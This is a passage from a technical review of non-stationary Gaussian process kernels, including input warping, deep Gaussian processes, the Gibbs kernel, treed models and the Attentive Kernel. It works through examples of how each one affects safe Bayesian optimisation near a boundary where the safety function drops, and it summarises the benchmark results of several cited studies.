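| Support vector machine | 24.6 ± 0.9 (100) | 24.1 ± 0.1 (100) |

Warping matched or beat the unwarped model in every test, sometimes with less than half the evaluations, and its results varied much less between runs. It also found better settings for a convolutional neural network with 21 hyperparameters. For learning rates, the fitted curves resembled the logarithm that practitioners already use. As evaluations accumulated, the curves became more extreme and their uncertainty shrank.

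That is good evidence that many tuning problems are non-stationary and that a simple warp captures much of the non-stationarity. However, Snoek and colleagues describe their method as a remedy for "mild" variation in the lengthscale. Also, a bad trial in these benchmarks wasted only computing time, and the optimiser could test anywhere, including where the function changes fastest.

### The boundary example with a warp

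In the previous section's worked example, the safety function dropped from 1 to $-1$ at $x=0.25$. With a lengthscale of 0.2 and $\beta=2$, one reading of 1 at $x=0.20$ led the SafeOpt rule to admit the unsafe input 0.26. Suppose the engineer knows roughly where the drop is and warps the input with $a=6$ and $b=20$, which makes the warping curve steep between about 0.1 and 0.35.

The warp moves 0.20 to 0.383 and 0.26 to 0.664. The two inputs were 0.06 apart and are now 0.281 apart, so the correlation between them falls from 0.956 to

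$$e^{-0.281^2/(2\cdot 0.2^2)}=0.373.$$

The posterior mean at 0.26 is 0.373 and the standard deviation is 0.928, so the lower bound is $0.373-2\times0.928=-1.48$, and the rule now excludes this unsafe input.

At $x=0.20$ the slope of the warp is 4.9, so the model's effective lengthscale there is 0.041. A stationary kernel with a lengthscale of 0.04 gave almost the same lower bound, $-1.57$, but it was equally cautious everywhere, whereas the warped model is cautious only near the drop. After a single reading of 1 at $x=0.10$, the warped model admits every input from 0 to 0.14, which is 56 per cent of the safe inputs. The stationary kernel with the short lengthscale would admit 15 per cent.

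The protection near the drop is still temporary. If the search keeps testing at the right-hand edge of the safe set, it tests 0.20, 0.219 and then 0.245, and reads 1 each time. After the third reading, the lower bound at 0.26 is 0.70, so the rule admits 0.26 to the safe set. Like a short fixed lengthscale, a continuous warp delays this error but doesn't prevent it, because it can only put more distance around a jump.

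### What stretching costs elsewhere

The same warp maps $x=0.5$ to 0.998 and $x=1$ to 1, so it compresses the right half of the range into an interval of length 0.002. Suppose the machine has a second safe range from 0.4 to 0.7, and the engineer knows that the setting 0.5 is safe. A reading of 1 there gives a lower bound of 0.98 at $x=1$, so the rule admits the entire right half, including the unsafe settings above 0.7. Without the warp, the same reading would admit only settings between 0.41 and 0.59, all of which are safe.

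This trade-off does not depend on the particular curve. A warp of the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself has an average slope of exactly 1, so if its slope is above 1 in one place, it must be below 1 in another. With a lengthscale of 0.2, the interval is five lengthscales long both before and after the warp, and only their distribution changes. Where the slope is below 1, the model becomes more confident than it was with the stationary kernel. This does no harm if the function really is level there, but otherwise the model is overconfident.

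How much a warp lengthens the lengthscale away from the drop depends on the curve. A warp made of straight pieces, with slope 5 over a stretch 0.1 wide around the drop, would have a slope of 0.56 everywhere else. The lengthscale there would be 0.36 instead of 0.2, which is less cautious but not reckless. The Beta curve lengthens it far more because, when $a$ and $b$ are well above 1, the curve is almost flat towards both ends of the range.

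Shortening the base lengthscale does not fix the problem with the Beta curve. The lengthscale would have to be below 0.0043 to stop a reading at 0.5 from certifying $x=1$ as safe, and each test near $x=0.20$ would then certify only inputs within about 0.0004 of it.

The RKHS norm registers both the gain and the cost. For the exponential kernel, substituting the warped coordinate into the norm formula of the previous section gives

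$$\lVert f\rVert_{k_w}^2=\frac{\ell}{2}\int\frac{f'(x)^2}{w'(x)}\,dx+\frac{1}{2\ell}\int f(x)^2\,w'(x)\,dx,$$

plus half the squared function value at each end of the range. Dividing by $w'(x)$ makes a drop cheaper where the warp stretches and more expensive where it squeezes.

When the function falls from 1 to $-1$ over a width of 0.01, starting at 0.25, the warp lowers the smallest valid norm bound $B$ from 6.6 to 3.6. A search that uses the valid bound would then need about 50 tests instead of 88 to extend the safe set from 0.20 down to 0. If the same drop starts at 0.75, the smallest valid $B$ under this warp is about 8,000. A search that used this bound would remain safe but could hardly expand the safe set, and a search that kept $\beta=2$ would be badly overconfident.

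### Boundaries that a warp cannot follow or has not seen

Warping each input separately is also limited when the boundary runs diagonally. Suppose two controller gains are safe only while their sum stays below 1. The boundary is then a line that passes through every value of both gains. To stretch the space along the whole line, at least one of the two warping curves would have to be steep over much of its range, but its average slope is only 1. A curved boundary causes the same difficulty. Rotating the axes first would help with a straight diagonal, but only if the engineer knew its direction. The older deformations of a two-dimensional map do not have this limit because they move both coordinates together.

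The example also assumed that the engineer knew where the drop was. A safe search has to learn the warp from readings on the safe side, and those readings can favour the wrong warp. Suppose the first two tests, at 0.15 and 0.20, both return exactly 1. The marginal likelihood of this pair is 3.9 times as high under the model without a warp, with the lengthscale still at 0.2, as under the warp with $a=6$ and $b=20$. Level readings favour warps that squeeze the region the search has just visited, just as they favour a longer lengthscale, even though the drop is next to that region.

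The usual prior does not correct this. With variance 0.75 on the logarithms of $a$ and $b$, its density at $a=6$, $b=20$ is about 3,400 times lower than at the straight line. Averaging over warps would give this protective warp very little weight until a reading showed that the function had begun to fall. Safe readings can supply that evidence in time if the function falls gradually before it reaches the threshold, but not if it stays level up to the edge. In that case, only a prior that already makes a drop near the edge likely will stretch that region.

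### Deep Gaussian processes

Instead of a curve with two parameters, the warp can itself be a Gaussian process. The first process turns each input into one or more hidden coordinates, and a second process, with an ordinary stationary kernel, maps these to the output. For tested inputs $X$, hidden values $W$ and readings $y$, the simplest version is

$$W\sim\mathcal N\big(0,K(X)\big),\qquad y\mid W\sim\mathcal N\big(0,K(W)+\lambda I\big),$$

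where $K(\cdot)$ is the kernel matrix of the points in brackets and each layer has its own lengthscale. Booth and colleagues trace this model to work on spatial deformation by Alexandra Schmidt and Anthony O'Hagan in 2003. Machine-learning researchers reinvented it ten years later and named it the deep Gaussian process. Adding more hidden layers makes it deeper.

The warp is now uncertain, just as the function is. Predictions must average over all hidden values compatible with the readings, and no formula does this exactly. Sauer, Gramacy and Higdon (2021), in *Active Learning for Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates*, draw samples of $W$ with elliptical slice sampling, which mixes the current hidden values with a fresh draw from the prior and shrinks the change until the new values fit the readings well enough. Each sample gives a warp, with an ordinary posterior mean and variance. The final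 variance is the average of these variances plus the variance of the means.

Input warping allows error bars to be wide where the function is rough and narrow where it is smooth. Sauer and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional function that oscillates quickly, then stays constant, then oscillates slowly. They started each model with 10 readings and added 25 more at the points predicted to reduce that model's uncertainty most. While readings were few, the two-layer model had a much lower error than an ordinary Gaussian process, and more of its readings were in the region of quick oscillation. By 35 readings, the ordinary model had a slightly lower prediction error, but the two-layer model still scored better on a measure that also takes the error bars into account. A three-layer model did well on average but badly overfitted the noise in some of the 100 repetitions.

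They also returned to the NASA rocket booster, whose behaviour changes at the speed of sound. When the deep models were used to choose 300 simulated runs, more than half fell below Mach 2, where most of the change occurs, and the models predicted better than a stationary model. The model that splits the input space into regions did better still, but it had an advantage because it had generated the data used in place of the real simulator. When all models received 300 randomly placed runs instead, the deep models' errors were substantially larger, so they depend on having data where the function changes. On a satellite-drag simulator with seven inputs, deep models usually reached an average error of 1 per cent with fewer than 500 runs, compared with 1,000 in an earlier study that used an ordinary Gaussian process over a restricted part of the input space.

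Computation is the most obvious drawback. The sampler needs thousands of draws, each with several matrix calculations, and Booth and colleagues put the practical limit at several hundred data points without further approximation. A safe search with a few tens of tests is well below that limit. Variational inference, a common faster method, replaces the sampling with optimisation over a simple family of distributions, but they warn that it oversimplifies the uncertainty. When they compared five methods on drag data for the Hubble telescope, with 10,000 training runs, the sampled deep model did better than a stationary one, and the variational deep model did worst.

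The hidden values are not tied to a fixed interval, so the warp can stretch one region without squeezing another. They also need not keep the inputs in order, so the warp can fold and place distant inputs close together. In the one-dimensional experiment, it bent the slowly oscillating region towards the fast one. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the slow region received the fewest tests because the model was using information from elsewhere. In a safe search, this could let an untested region enter the safe set because of readings from a distant one.

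Averaging over many warps reduces this risk, because different samples place an untested region in different positions. A shortcut in the same study removes part of this protection by replacing the uncertain hidden value at a new input with its mean in each sample. Sauer and colleagues report that this understates the uncertainty only slightly and had no detectable effect on which tests their method chose. However, the mean returns to zero far from all tested inputs, so these distant inputs all receive nearly the same hidden coordinate. This matters more in a safety decision than when the only aim is to choose informative simulations.

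A deep Gaussian process can represent uncertainty about where the function changes, but when the readings so far are all flat, that uncertainty comes from its prior. The bounds used to derive $\beta$ also assume a single fixed kernel, so they do not apply to an average over sampled warps.

### A fixed library of warps

Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges (2026), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels*, show how to choose the warp from the data and still prove a guarantee about the search. The user specifies a finite library of $N$ warps before the first test. In the paper's experiments, these are Beta curves with shape parameters taken from a grid. Each warp $w_i$ defines a kernel $k_i(x,x')=k(w_i(x),w_i(x'))$, and all the kernels use the same data.

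In each round, the algorithm selects one warp, for instance the one with the highest marginal likelihood, and tests the input with the highest upper confidence bound under that warp. It then adds the reading to the shared data. The theorem holds however the selection rule uses past readings.

The proof rests on several assumptions about the function, the kernel, the warps and the noise:

- In at least one admissible coordinate system, the function has a bounded RKHS norm under the base kernel. That system need not be in the library.
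- On each warped domain, the kernel's function space coincides with a Sobolev space, a standard class of functions with a set number of square-integrable derivatives. Matérn kernels satisfy this for suitable smoothness values.
- Every warp is smooth and invertible, and one common bound holds for the derivatives of all the warps and their inverses.
- The measurement noise is bounded and averages to zero given the past.

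Smooth changes of coordinates keep a function in the same Sobolev space. The function therefore has a finite norm under every kernel in the library, and a single constant $C$ bounds all these norms. No warp has to be the true one. The older confidence bound of Srinivas and colleagues then applies to each kernel separately, and dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by $N$ makes all the bounds hold together. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every warp, every round $t$ and every input, the function lies within $\beta_t$ posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean, where

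$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2C^2+300\,\Gamma_t\ln^3\!\frac{tN}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the maximum information gain, the largest value of $\tfrac12\ln\det(I+K/\lambda)$ over all choices of $t$ inputs. Warping does not increase it, because the warped inputs stay inside the original unit cube.

The theorem concerns regret, the gap between the best possible value and the value at the tested input. Summed over $T$ rounds, the regret satisfies

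$$R_T\le 2\beta_T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\ln(1+1/\lambda)}\,N\,T\,\Gamma_T}.$$

If $\beta_T^2\Gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per round goes to zero. The factor $\sqrt N$ comes from switching kernels. With one fixed kernel, the variances at the tested inputs add up to a single determinant because the intermediate terms cancel. When the kernel changes between rounds, these terms no longer cancel, so the proof includes a term for every warp in the library in every round.

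For the 256 warps in the one-dimensional experiments, $\sqrt N$ is 16. This number grows quickly with dimension, because the library contains every combination of the curves for the separate inputs. The two-dimensional experiment used 36 curves per input, which gives 1,296 warps. With six inputs, 36 curves per input would give about 2.2 billion warps, and $\sqrt N$ would be 46,656. The bound is smaller if the algorithm settles on a few warps, but the worst case stays the same.

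Four diagnostics, each run once, show when the method helps. On a flat function with one very narrow peak, the final regret was about 0.02, compared with 0.4 for a fixed kernel. On a function distorted by a known Beta curve, the regret was 0.007, compared with 0.04, and the selected shape parameters (28.01 and 8.07) were close to the true ones (25.093 and 8.073). On a two-dimensional function with narrow ridges, the regret was 0.00008, compared with 0.3. The fourth function was already stationary. On it, the method selected an unnecessary warp, covered the left of the range less well and ended with a regret of 0.001, ten times that of the fixed kernel.

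A harder benchmark has a narrow global peak and a broad local one. The 16 starting points surround the global peak, but none lies on it. In 50 runs, the library method got past the local peak 47 times and came within 0.01 of the optimum 40 times. The search with the fixed kernel stayed trapped at the local peak. Expected improvement, a different search rule, also stayed trapped even with the correct warp, so good coordinates were not enough without a rule that explores uncertain regions.

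In the last comparison, each method tuned a small image classifier over 20 runs. The library method reached a validation loss of 0.358, against 0.374 for a fixed kernel on linear scales and 0.369 for one on hand-chosen logarithmic scales. The continuous warping of Snoek and colleagues, which has no such guarantee, did better than all three, at 0.331. Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges also tuned a program-repair system made of several AI agents, and the designs from two runs scored 29 and 25 per cent higher than an engineer's. They ran no other optimiser on that problem, so the gain may not be due to warping.

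The theorem guarantees that the algorithm converges, but not that its tests satisfy a safety constraint. It bounds the total shortfall over many rounds but doesn't limit how bad any single test may be, and the algorithm deliberately tests inputs whose value is still uncertain. In the narrow-peak diagnostic, the algorithm learned its warp from readings on the peak itself. A safe search near a drop in the safety function would have to learn the warp without testing inputs beyond the drop.

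The confidence bounds are more relevant to safe search than the regret bound. Because they hold for all warps at once, a search could admit an input as soon as its lower bound under any one warp reached the threshold, and the probability of any mistake would stay below $\delta$. However, the search would need a value for $\beta_t$. With 256 warps, 30 rounds, a failure probability of 5 per cent and an information gain of only 1, the second term alone makes $\beta_t$ more than 700, compared with 280 for a single kernel. The error bars would then be so wide that the search would admit almost no inputs.

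The constant $C$ is a bigger obstacle. The proof shows that $C$ is finite, but its value in the proof depends on how strongly any warp in the library squeezes the inputs. For the narrow peak, the algorithm selected a Beta curve with parameters 30.00 and 8.07 on a range from 0.01 to 0.99. At the left end of that range, the slope of the curve is below $10^{-49}$, so the derivative of its inverse exceeds $10^{49}$. The regret theorem still holds because it describes what happens as the number of rounds grows without limit, but a safety rule would have to include $C$ in the error bar before the first test.

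## Kernels that change with location or cut correlation at a boundary

A warp of the interval $[0, 1]$ onto itself can stretch one part of the range only by compressing another. The alternative is to keep the original coordinates and let the lengthscale, $\ell(x)$, vary with the input. The lengthscale can then be short near a steep drop without being longer elsewhere.

### The Gibbs kernel

Putting $\ell(x)$ straight into the squared-exponential formula does not always produce a valid kernel. Mark Gibbs gave a version that works for one input in his 1997 Cambridge thesis:

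$$k(x,x')=\sigma_f^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right).$$

If $\ell$ is constant, the square root equals 1 and the ordinary squared exponential returns.

Take again the safety function that drops from 1 to $-1$ at $x=0.25$, with a threshold of 0 and one noise-free reading of 1 at $x=0.20$. Let the lengthscale be 0.2 up to the drop and 0.04 from there on. The correlation between 0.20 and 0.26 is then

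$$\sqrt{\frac{2\cdot0.2\cdot0.04}{0.2^2+0.04^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{0.06^2}{0.2^2+0.04^2}\right)=0.620\times0.917=0.57.$$

The posterior mean at 0.26 is 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.82. With $\beta=2$ the lower bound is about $-1.08$, so the SafeOpt rule excludes this unsafe input. Nothing has changed to the left of the drop, because both inputs in any pair there have a lengthscale of 0.2. Given the reading, the rule still admits 58 per cent of the safe inputs, compared with 15 per cent under a stationary lengthscale of 0.04.

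Most of this protection comes from the square root. The exponential alone would give a correlation of 0.917 and a lower bound of 0.12, and the rule would admit 0.26.

The formula also needs the square root to be a valid kernel. Suppose the inputs 0.26 and 0.34 both have a lengthscale of 0.04, which gives them a correlation of 0.14. Without the square root, the input 0.20 would have a correlation of 0.92 with the first and 0.62 with the second, and no three random variables can have these correlations. After noise-free tests at 0.20 and 0.26, the usual formula for posterior variance would then give $-0.59$ at 0.34, whereas with the square root it gives 0.84.

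Noack, Luo and Risser (2024), in *A Unifying Perspective on Non-Stationary Kernels for Deeper Gaussian Processes*, review a construction that shows where the factor comes from. Spread independent random noise along the input axis, and let the function's value at $x$ be a weighted sum of that noise, with weights $\kappa_x(u)$ that form a bump centred on $x$. The covariance of two values is the overlap of their bumps:

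$$k(x,x')=\int\kappa_x(u)\,\kappa_{x'}(u)\,du.$$

Every function of this form is a valid kernel because the variance of any weighted sum $\sum_i a_i f(x_i)$ is the integral of a square, $\int\big(\sum_i a_i\kappa_{x_i}(u)\big)^2du$, which cannot be negative. Gaussian bumps with widths proportional to $\ell(x)$, scaled so that $f(x)$ has the same variance everywhere, give the Gibbs kernel. Bumps of different widths overlap only partly even when they share a centre, and the square-root factor in the Gibbs kernel is the size of that overlap.

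### Several inputs

Christopher Paciorek and Mark Schervish extended the idea to several inputs in 2003. They replaced the lengthscale with a matrix $\Sigma(x)$ that describes an ellipse around each input. James and Guinness (2025), in *A Framework for Nonstationary Gaussian Processes with Neural Network Parameters*, give the general form, with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that can also vary:

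$$k(x,x')=\sigma(x)\,\sigma(x')\,\frac{|\Sigma(x)|^{1/4}\,|\Sigma(x')|^{1/4}}{\left|\tfrac12\big(\Sigma(x)+\Sigma(x')\big)\right|^{1/2}}\;k_{\text{iso}}\!\left(\sqrt{Q(x,x')}\right),$$

$$Q(x,x')=(x-x')^\top\left(\frac{\Sigma(x)+\Sigma(x')}{2}\right)^{-1}(x-x').$$

The bars denote determinants, and $k_{\text{iso}}$ is any kernel that depends only on distance, such as a Matérn kernel. For one-dimensional inputs with $\Sigma=\ell^2$ and $k_{\text{iso}}(r)=e^{-r^2/2}$, the formula reduces to the Gibbs kernel.

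The ellipses can follow a diagonal boundary, which a separate warp for each input cannot. Near the limit on the sum of two controller gains, for example, they can be long along the boundary and short across it. With lengthscales of 0.2 and 0.04, a step of 0.06 along the boundary leaves a correlation of 0.96, and the same step across it leaves 0.32. The drawback is the number of unknowns, since a symmetric matrix has 3 free entries for two inputs and 21 for six, and these entries may differ at every location.

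A simpler version keeps the neighbourhoods round by using the same lengthscale in every direction at each point. *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* (Ovadia, 2026) uses it as a comparison method. It is the Gibbs formula with the fraction under the root raised to the power $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Because of this exponent, a change in lengthscale lowers the correlation more when there are more inputs. If the lengthscale changes fivefold, from 0.2 to 0.04, the correlation between neighbouring points is at most 0.62 with one input, 0.38 with two and 0.06 with six. With six inputs, a change this large therefore removes almost all correlation between points on either side of it, even if the function is smooth there.

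### Letting the signal variance vary

A second way to make a kernel depend on location is to scale it:

$$k(x,x')=g(x)\,g(x')\,k_s(x,x'),$$

where $k_s$ is stationary. This is the covariance of $g(x)u(x)$, where $u$ is a Gaussian process with kernel $k_s$. The function varies more where $g$ is large, and its prior variance is larger there too. A warp cannot produce this effect.

In the boundary example, a large $g$ beyond the drop widens the error bars there but does not make the rule more cautious. The factor $g(x)$ multiplies both the posterior mean and the standard deviation, so the lower bound keeps its sign. If $g$ is 1 at the tested input and 3 at 0.26, and the lengthscale is 0.2 everywhere, the lower bound at 0.26 rises from 0.37 to 1.11, and the rule still admits the unsafe input.

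This happens whenever the threshold equals the prior mean, which is zero here. A larger $g$ can push an uncertain input out of the safe set if the threshold is below the prior mean, and can bring one in if the threshold is above it. An engineer who wants a variable signal variance to add caution therefore needs to check first where the threshold lies relative to the prior mean.

Adding several such products does change the correlations. With $k=\big(g_1(x)g_1(x')+g_2(x)g_2(x')\big)k_s(x,x')$, the function values at two inputs are uncorrelated if $g_1$ is zero at one input and $g_2$ is zero at the other. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are nonzero on separate parts of the range, the function values on one part are independent of those on the other.

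### A jump needs more than a short lengthscale

The Gibbs kernel worked in the boundary example because the lengthscale changed exactly at the drop. Fitting the kernel to readings from both sides might instead give a short lengthscale on both sides, since the function changes quickly there. With $\ell=0.04$ on either side, the model makes the same error as a stationary one once a test is close enough to the jump. For example, a reading of 1 at 0.249 gives a lower bound of 0.90 at the unsafe point 0.251.

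A short lengthscale reduces the distance over which a reading affects predictions, but the effect still extends in every direction. At a jump, readings on one side should not affect predictions on the other, however close together they are. Chen, Khardon and Liu (2022), in *AK*, illustrate this with a function made of five pieces separated by sharp transitions. The function oscillates quickly in the third piece and varies gently in the others. A stationary kernel either produces spurious wiggles in the gentle pieces or smooths away the oscillation. Letting the lengthscale vary solves that problem, but at the transitions the lengthscale can only become very small, which gives poor predictions if the samples there are sparse.

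### Separate models for separate regions

The treed Gaussian process, which Gramacy and Lee used for the NASA rocket booster, removes the connection altogether. A tree splits the input space by a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as whether the speed is below Mach 1, so every region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Each region $\nu$ has its own Gaussian process with its own lengthscales, variance, noise level and linear trend. Apart from the trend, the kernel for a given tree $\mathcal T$ is

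$$k_{\mathcal T}(x,x')=\begin{cases}k_\nu(x,x') & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ both lie in region } \nu,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so the method puts a prior on trees and samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler adds, removes, moves and swaps splits, rotates parts of the tree, and updates the parameters of each regional model. Predictions average over the sampled trees. A single tree's prediction can jump at a region's edge, but the average tends to be smooth where the edge's location is uncertain, and its variance is higher there. When the data clearly indicate a jump, as they do for the booster, the average can keep it.

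That extra variance is useful in a safe search. Suppose that every region in the boundary example uses a lengthscale of 0.2 and no trend, and that a split separates 0.20 from 0.26 with posterior probability $p$. With the split, the prediction at 0.26 has mean 0 and variance 1. Without it, the mean is 0.956 and the variance 0.086. The average over both cases has

$$\mu=0.956\,(1-p),\qquad \sigma^2=0.086\,(1-p)+p+0.956^2\,p\,(1-p).$$

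With $\beta=2$ the lower bound falls below zero once $p$ exceeds 0.064, so a small probability of a boundary is enough to exclude the input. But a prior that assumes exactly one split, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, gives the gap from 0.20 to 0.26 a probability of only 0.06. One reading cannot change this probability, and because it is just below the threshold, the rule admits the unsafe input.

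The regions are also not fully independent. In Gramacy and Lee's prior, the trend coefficients of all regions scatter around a common, unknown value, so readings from a safe region still have some influence on the expected trend in a region without readings.

Splits parallel to the axes suit many engineering simulations, and Gramacy and Lee report that the method also compares well on functions that such splits fit less naturally, including one whose correlation varies with distance from a centre. A diagonal boundary, such as the limit on the sum of two gains, must be approximated by a staircase of boxes, each of which needs its own readings.

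### The Attentive Kernel

Chen, Khardon and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Robotic Information Gathering via Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes*, combine a choice of lengthscale with a way to cut correlations, in a single kernel that an ordinary Gaussian process can use. They fix $M$ lengthscales $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M$ in advance and never adjust them. A small neural network then assigns each input two vectors of $M$ positive numbers, a weight vector $w(x)$ and a membership vector $z(x)$. After scaling both to length 1, written $\bar w$ and $\bar z$, the Attentive Kernel is

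$$k(x,x')=\alpha\;\bar z(x)^\top\bar z(x')\,\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar w_m(x)\,\bar w_m(x')\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell_m^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the prior variance.

The sum is the covariance of $\sum_m \bar w_m(x)g_m(x)$, where the $g_m$ are independent Gaussian processes, each with its own fixed lengthscale. The weights select lengthscales by location, since they can be larger on the short lengthscales in rough areas and on the long ones in flat areas. Chen and colleagues preferred this to learning a lengthscale function from scratch, because training such a function is sensitive to the starting values and the distribution of the data.

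The product $\bar z(x)^\top\bar z(x')$ is a mask that equals 1 when two inputs have the same membership and approaches 0 when they belong to different groups. In the boundary example, suppose the inputs on both sides use the lengthscale 0.2, with memberships of $(0.95, 0.05)$ before the drop and $(0.05, 0.95)$ after it. The mask between the inputs 0.20 and 0.26 is 0.105, so the correlation falls from 0.956 to 0.10, and the lower bound is $-1.89$. This describes a step well, because the function is level on each side and its values on one side give little information about its values on the other.

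Lengthscale selection can also remove the correlation between two inputs. If the inputs put all their weight on different lengthscales, the sum is zero whatever the mask. The mask is therefore most useful when the function has similar lengthscales on both sides of a jump.

### Tests on elevation maps

Chen and colleagues tested the kernel on four elevation maps from NASA's Shuttle Radar Topography Mission. A simulated robot took noisy measurements of ground height at 700 points, and the model predicted the rest of the map. The first 50 measurements followed a fixed survey path across the area. The robot chose the rest using one of three strategies: picking points at random, picking the points where the model was least certain, or following a route that a robot with a limited turning rate could drive.

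The study compared the Attentive Kernel with a stationary squared exponential kernel, a Gibbs kernel whose lengthscale came from a neural network, and a deep kernel, which applies a stationary kernel to features from a neural network. The table gives the results for random points. The first number in each cell is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true heights, so predicting the average height everywhere would score about 1. The second is the negative log predictive density, which also penalises error bars that are too narrow or too wide. Both are averaged over the data collection and over ten runs, and lower is better.

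| Map | Stationary | Gibbs | Deep kernel | Attentive Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, mountains and ridges (N17E073) | 0.133 / 4.59 | 0.133 / 4.50 | 0.137 / 4.62 | 0.111 / 4.34 |
| Flat lakebed with two steep spots (N43W080) | 0.071 / 3.87 | 0.072 / 3.83 | 0.066 / 3.81 | 0.060 / 3.62 |
| Narrow rough strip, smoother below (N45W123) | 0.165 / 4.37 | 0.18 / 4.24 | 0.20 / 4.41 | 0.141 / 4.03 |
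| Flat on the left, rough on the right (N47W124) | 0.226 / 4.77 | 0.221 / 4.72 | 0.234 / 4.78 | 0.190 / 4.43 |

The Attentive Kernel scored best on every map. It typically gave the true heights a probability density 28 to 40 per cent higher than the stationary kernel did, as calculated from the difference in the second number. The other two non-stationary kernels did little better than the stationary one, and the deep kernel was sometimes worse. On the last map, after 570 samples, the Gibbs kernel's short lengthscales were in the lower right corner instead of the rough area.

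When the model chose its own points, the Attentive Kernel's error fell by a further 6 to 23 per cent, and no other kernel improved on all four maps. But its log density got slightly worse on every map, for example from 4.03 to 4.16 on the third. A safety rule depends on both accurate predictions and error bars that match the actual errors, and the better sampling improved only the predictions.

The lakebed is the map most like a safety function, because it is almost flat except in two places where the height changes sharply. When sampling points were chosen at random, all four kernels had nearly identical error curves, because too few samples fell on the steep spots. Chen and colleagues conclude that a non-stationary kernel can do better on this map only after the robot has found and sampled the steep spots.

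They also tested the kernel with parts removed. Performance dropped a great deal without lengthscale selection but did not change noticeably without the mask. They expect the mask to help at sharp transitions, which cover too small an area to affect an average over a whole map, but the evidence for this is the constructed five-piece function. Lengthscale selection may also have provided some of the mask's benefit. The mask has the least experimental support of the kernel's components, although it matters most at a safety boundary.

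Chen and colleagues also tested the method outdoors. A small robotic boat with a downward-pointing sonar mapped an 80-by-88-metre area of a flooded quarry, where quarry stones and old equipment lie on the bottom. The middle of the area is fairly flat, and two places have strong relief. The boat took most of its measurements where the depth changed sharply and few where the bottom was smooth. This demonstration used only one kernel, so it doesn't compare kernels, and a boat on the surface is in no danger when it crosses a steep slope on the lakebed.

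Experiments with the Attentive Kernel also took about three times as long as those with the stationary kernel. Chen and colleagues took only one optimisation step for each new sample, because all the non-stationary kernels predicted badly when they took more. In a separate test, the Attentive Kernel was less prone to overfitting than its rivals, but it could still overfit.

Negarandeh, Mora and Bostanabad (2025) independently tested the Attentive Kernel in *SEEK*, comparing it with their own kernel, a stationary Gaussian kernel, the Gibbs kernel and a deep kernel on four problems, with 16 repetitions each. The Attentive Kernel did not do well on any of them. On two, including the Mount St Helens terrain that Chen and colleagues had also used, the stationary kernel matched or beat the Gibbs, deep and Attentive kernels. Negarandeh and colleagues checked their implementation against the published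 code. They suspect that the recommended range of lengthscales does not carry over to other problems, and add that dense data reduce the benefit of a flexible kernel. The result suggests that the advantage on the elevation maps depends on the settings and may not hold elsewhere.

### A comparison with limited tuning effort

Noack and colleagues compared a stationary Matérn kernel, a kernel with variable signal variance built from two functions $g_1$ and $g_2$, a deep kernel and a deep Gaussian process. Because a method's performance for its inventors is a poor guide to how it will perform for an engineer, they set up each method with the effort they thought a practitioner would spend, which meant minutes for the stationary kernel and hours to days for the others.

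They used three datasets:

- 50 noisy readings of a one-dimensional function that oscillates quickly at both ends and is nearly straight in the middle
- daily maximum temperatures from weather stations across the United States, by longitude, latitude and time
- measurements from an X-ray scattering experiment on mixtures of polymers, with three inputs

To see how non-stationary each dataset was, they fitted a stationary model 100 times to small local samples and compared the fitted lengthscales and variances. These varied widely for the first and third datasets but little for the temperatures.

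In the one-dimensional test, the stationary kernel had 2 parameters, the variable-variance kernel 15 and the deep kernel 48. With three inputs, they had 3, 58 and 186. Noack and colleagues judged the predictions by their error on withheld points and by the continuous ranked probability score, which also accounts for the error bars.

On the one-dimensional function, the stationary kernel gave similar error bars everywhere, including the straight middle section, where the function is easy to predict. Both non-stationary kernels gave narrower bars there and predicted better. They performed about equally well, though the variable-variance kernel was slightly more accurate and the deep kernel took by far the longest to train. On the temperatures, both non-stationary kernels were slightly better than the stationary one. The deep kernel had a slightly better probabilistic score than the variable-variance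 kernel but needed about twice the computing time.

The deep kernel was clearly best on the X-ray data by both scores, yet it had by far the lowest marginal likelihood of the three. Noack and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising 186 parameters and expect a better optimiser to improve the result. An engineer choosing among these fitted models by marginal likelihood, the usual criterion, would therefore have rejected the one that predicted best.

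The deep Gaussian process did badly on all three datasets. Noack and colleagues tried two software packages and dropped the first because it produced visible artefacts on the one-dimensional function. The second smoothed away most of the variation, and its result depended heavily on the assumed noise level. It failed when they set that level too low and oversmoothed again when they set it slightly higher. After days of work, they reported the results as they were and noted that more effort might have changed them. The second package comes from the statisticians whose own experiments with deep Gaussian processes were much more successful, so the difference in results probably reflects expertise in tuning.

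Noack and colleagues conclude that stationary kernels are surprisingly competitive in accuracy and unbeatable for the computing time they need, but that non-stationary kernels estimate uncertainty better. This favours non-stationary kernels for safety decisions, which depend on the uncertainty estimates. However, the test points were chosen at random from the same data, so most had training points nearby. A safe search needs predictions for inputs at the edge of the data or beyond it, and Noack and colleagues warn that non-stationary kernels are hard to combine with extrapolation.

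### Networks that output kernel parameters

For the variable-variance kernel in that comparison, a person had to choose the number, position and type of the functions that make up $g$. James and Guinness instead use a neural network that takes an input $x$ and returns the kernel parameters for that location. It returns one positive number if only the standard deviation varies, or two if the noise level also varies. They train the network's weights by maximising the marginal likelihood, as in deep kernel learning. The user can switch to a different non-stationary kernel by changing only the network's last layer.

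In a deep kernel, the network moves the inputs, so it can place two distant inputs close together. Here the network leaves the inputs in place and adjusts only the kernel's parameters at each location. These parameters can also be plotted on a map and inspected.

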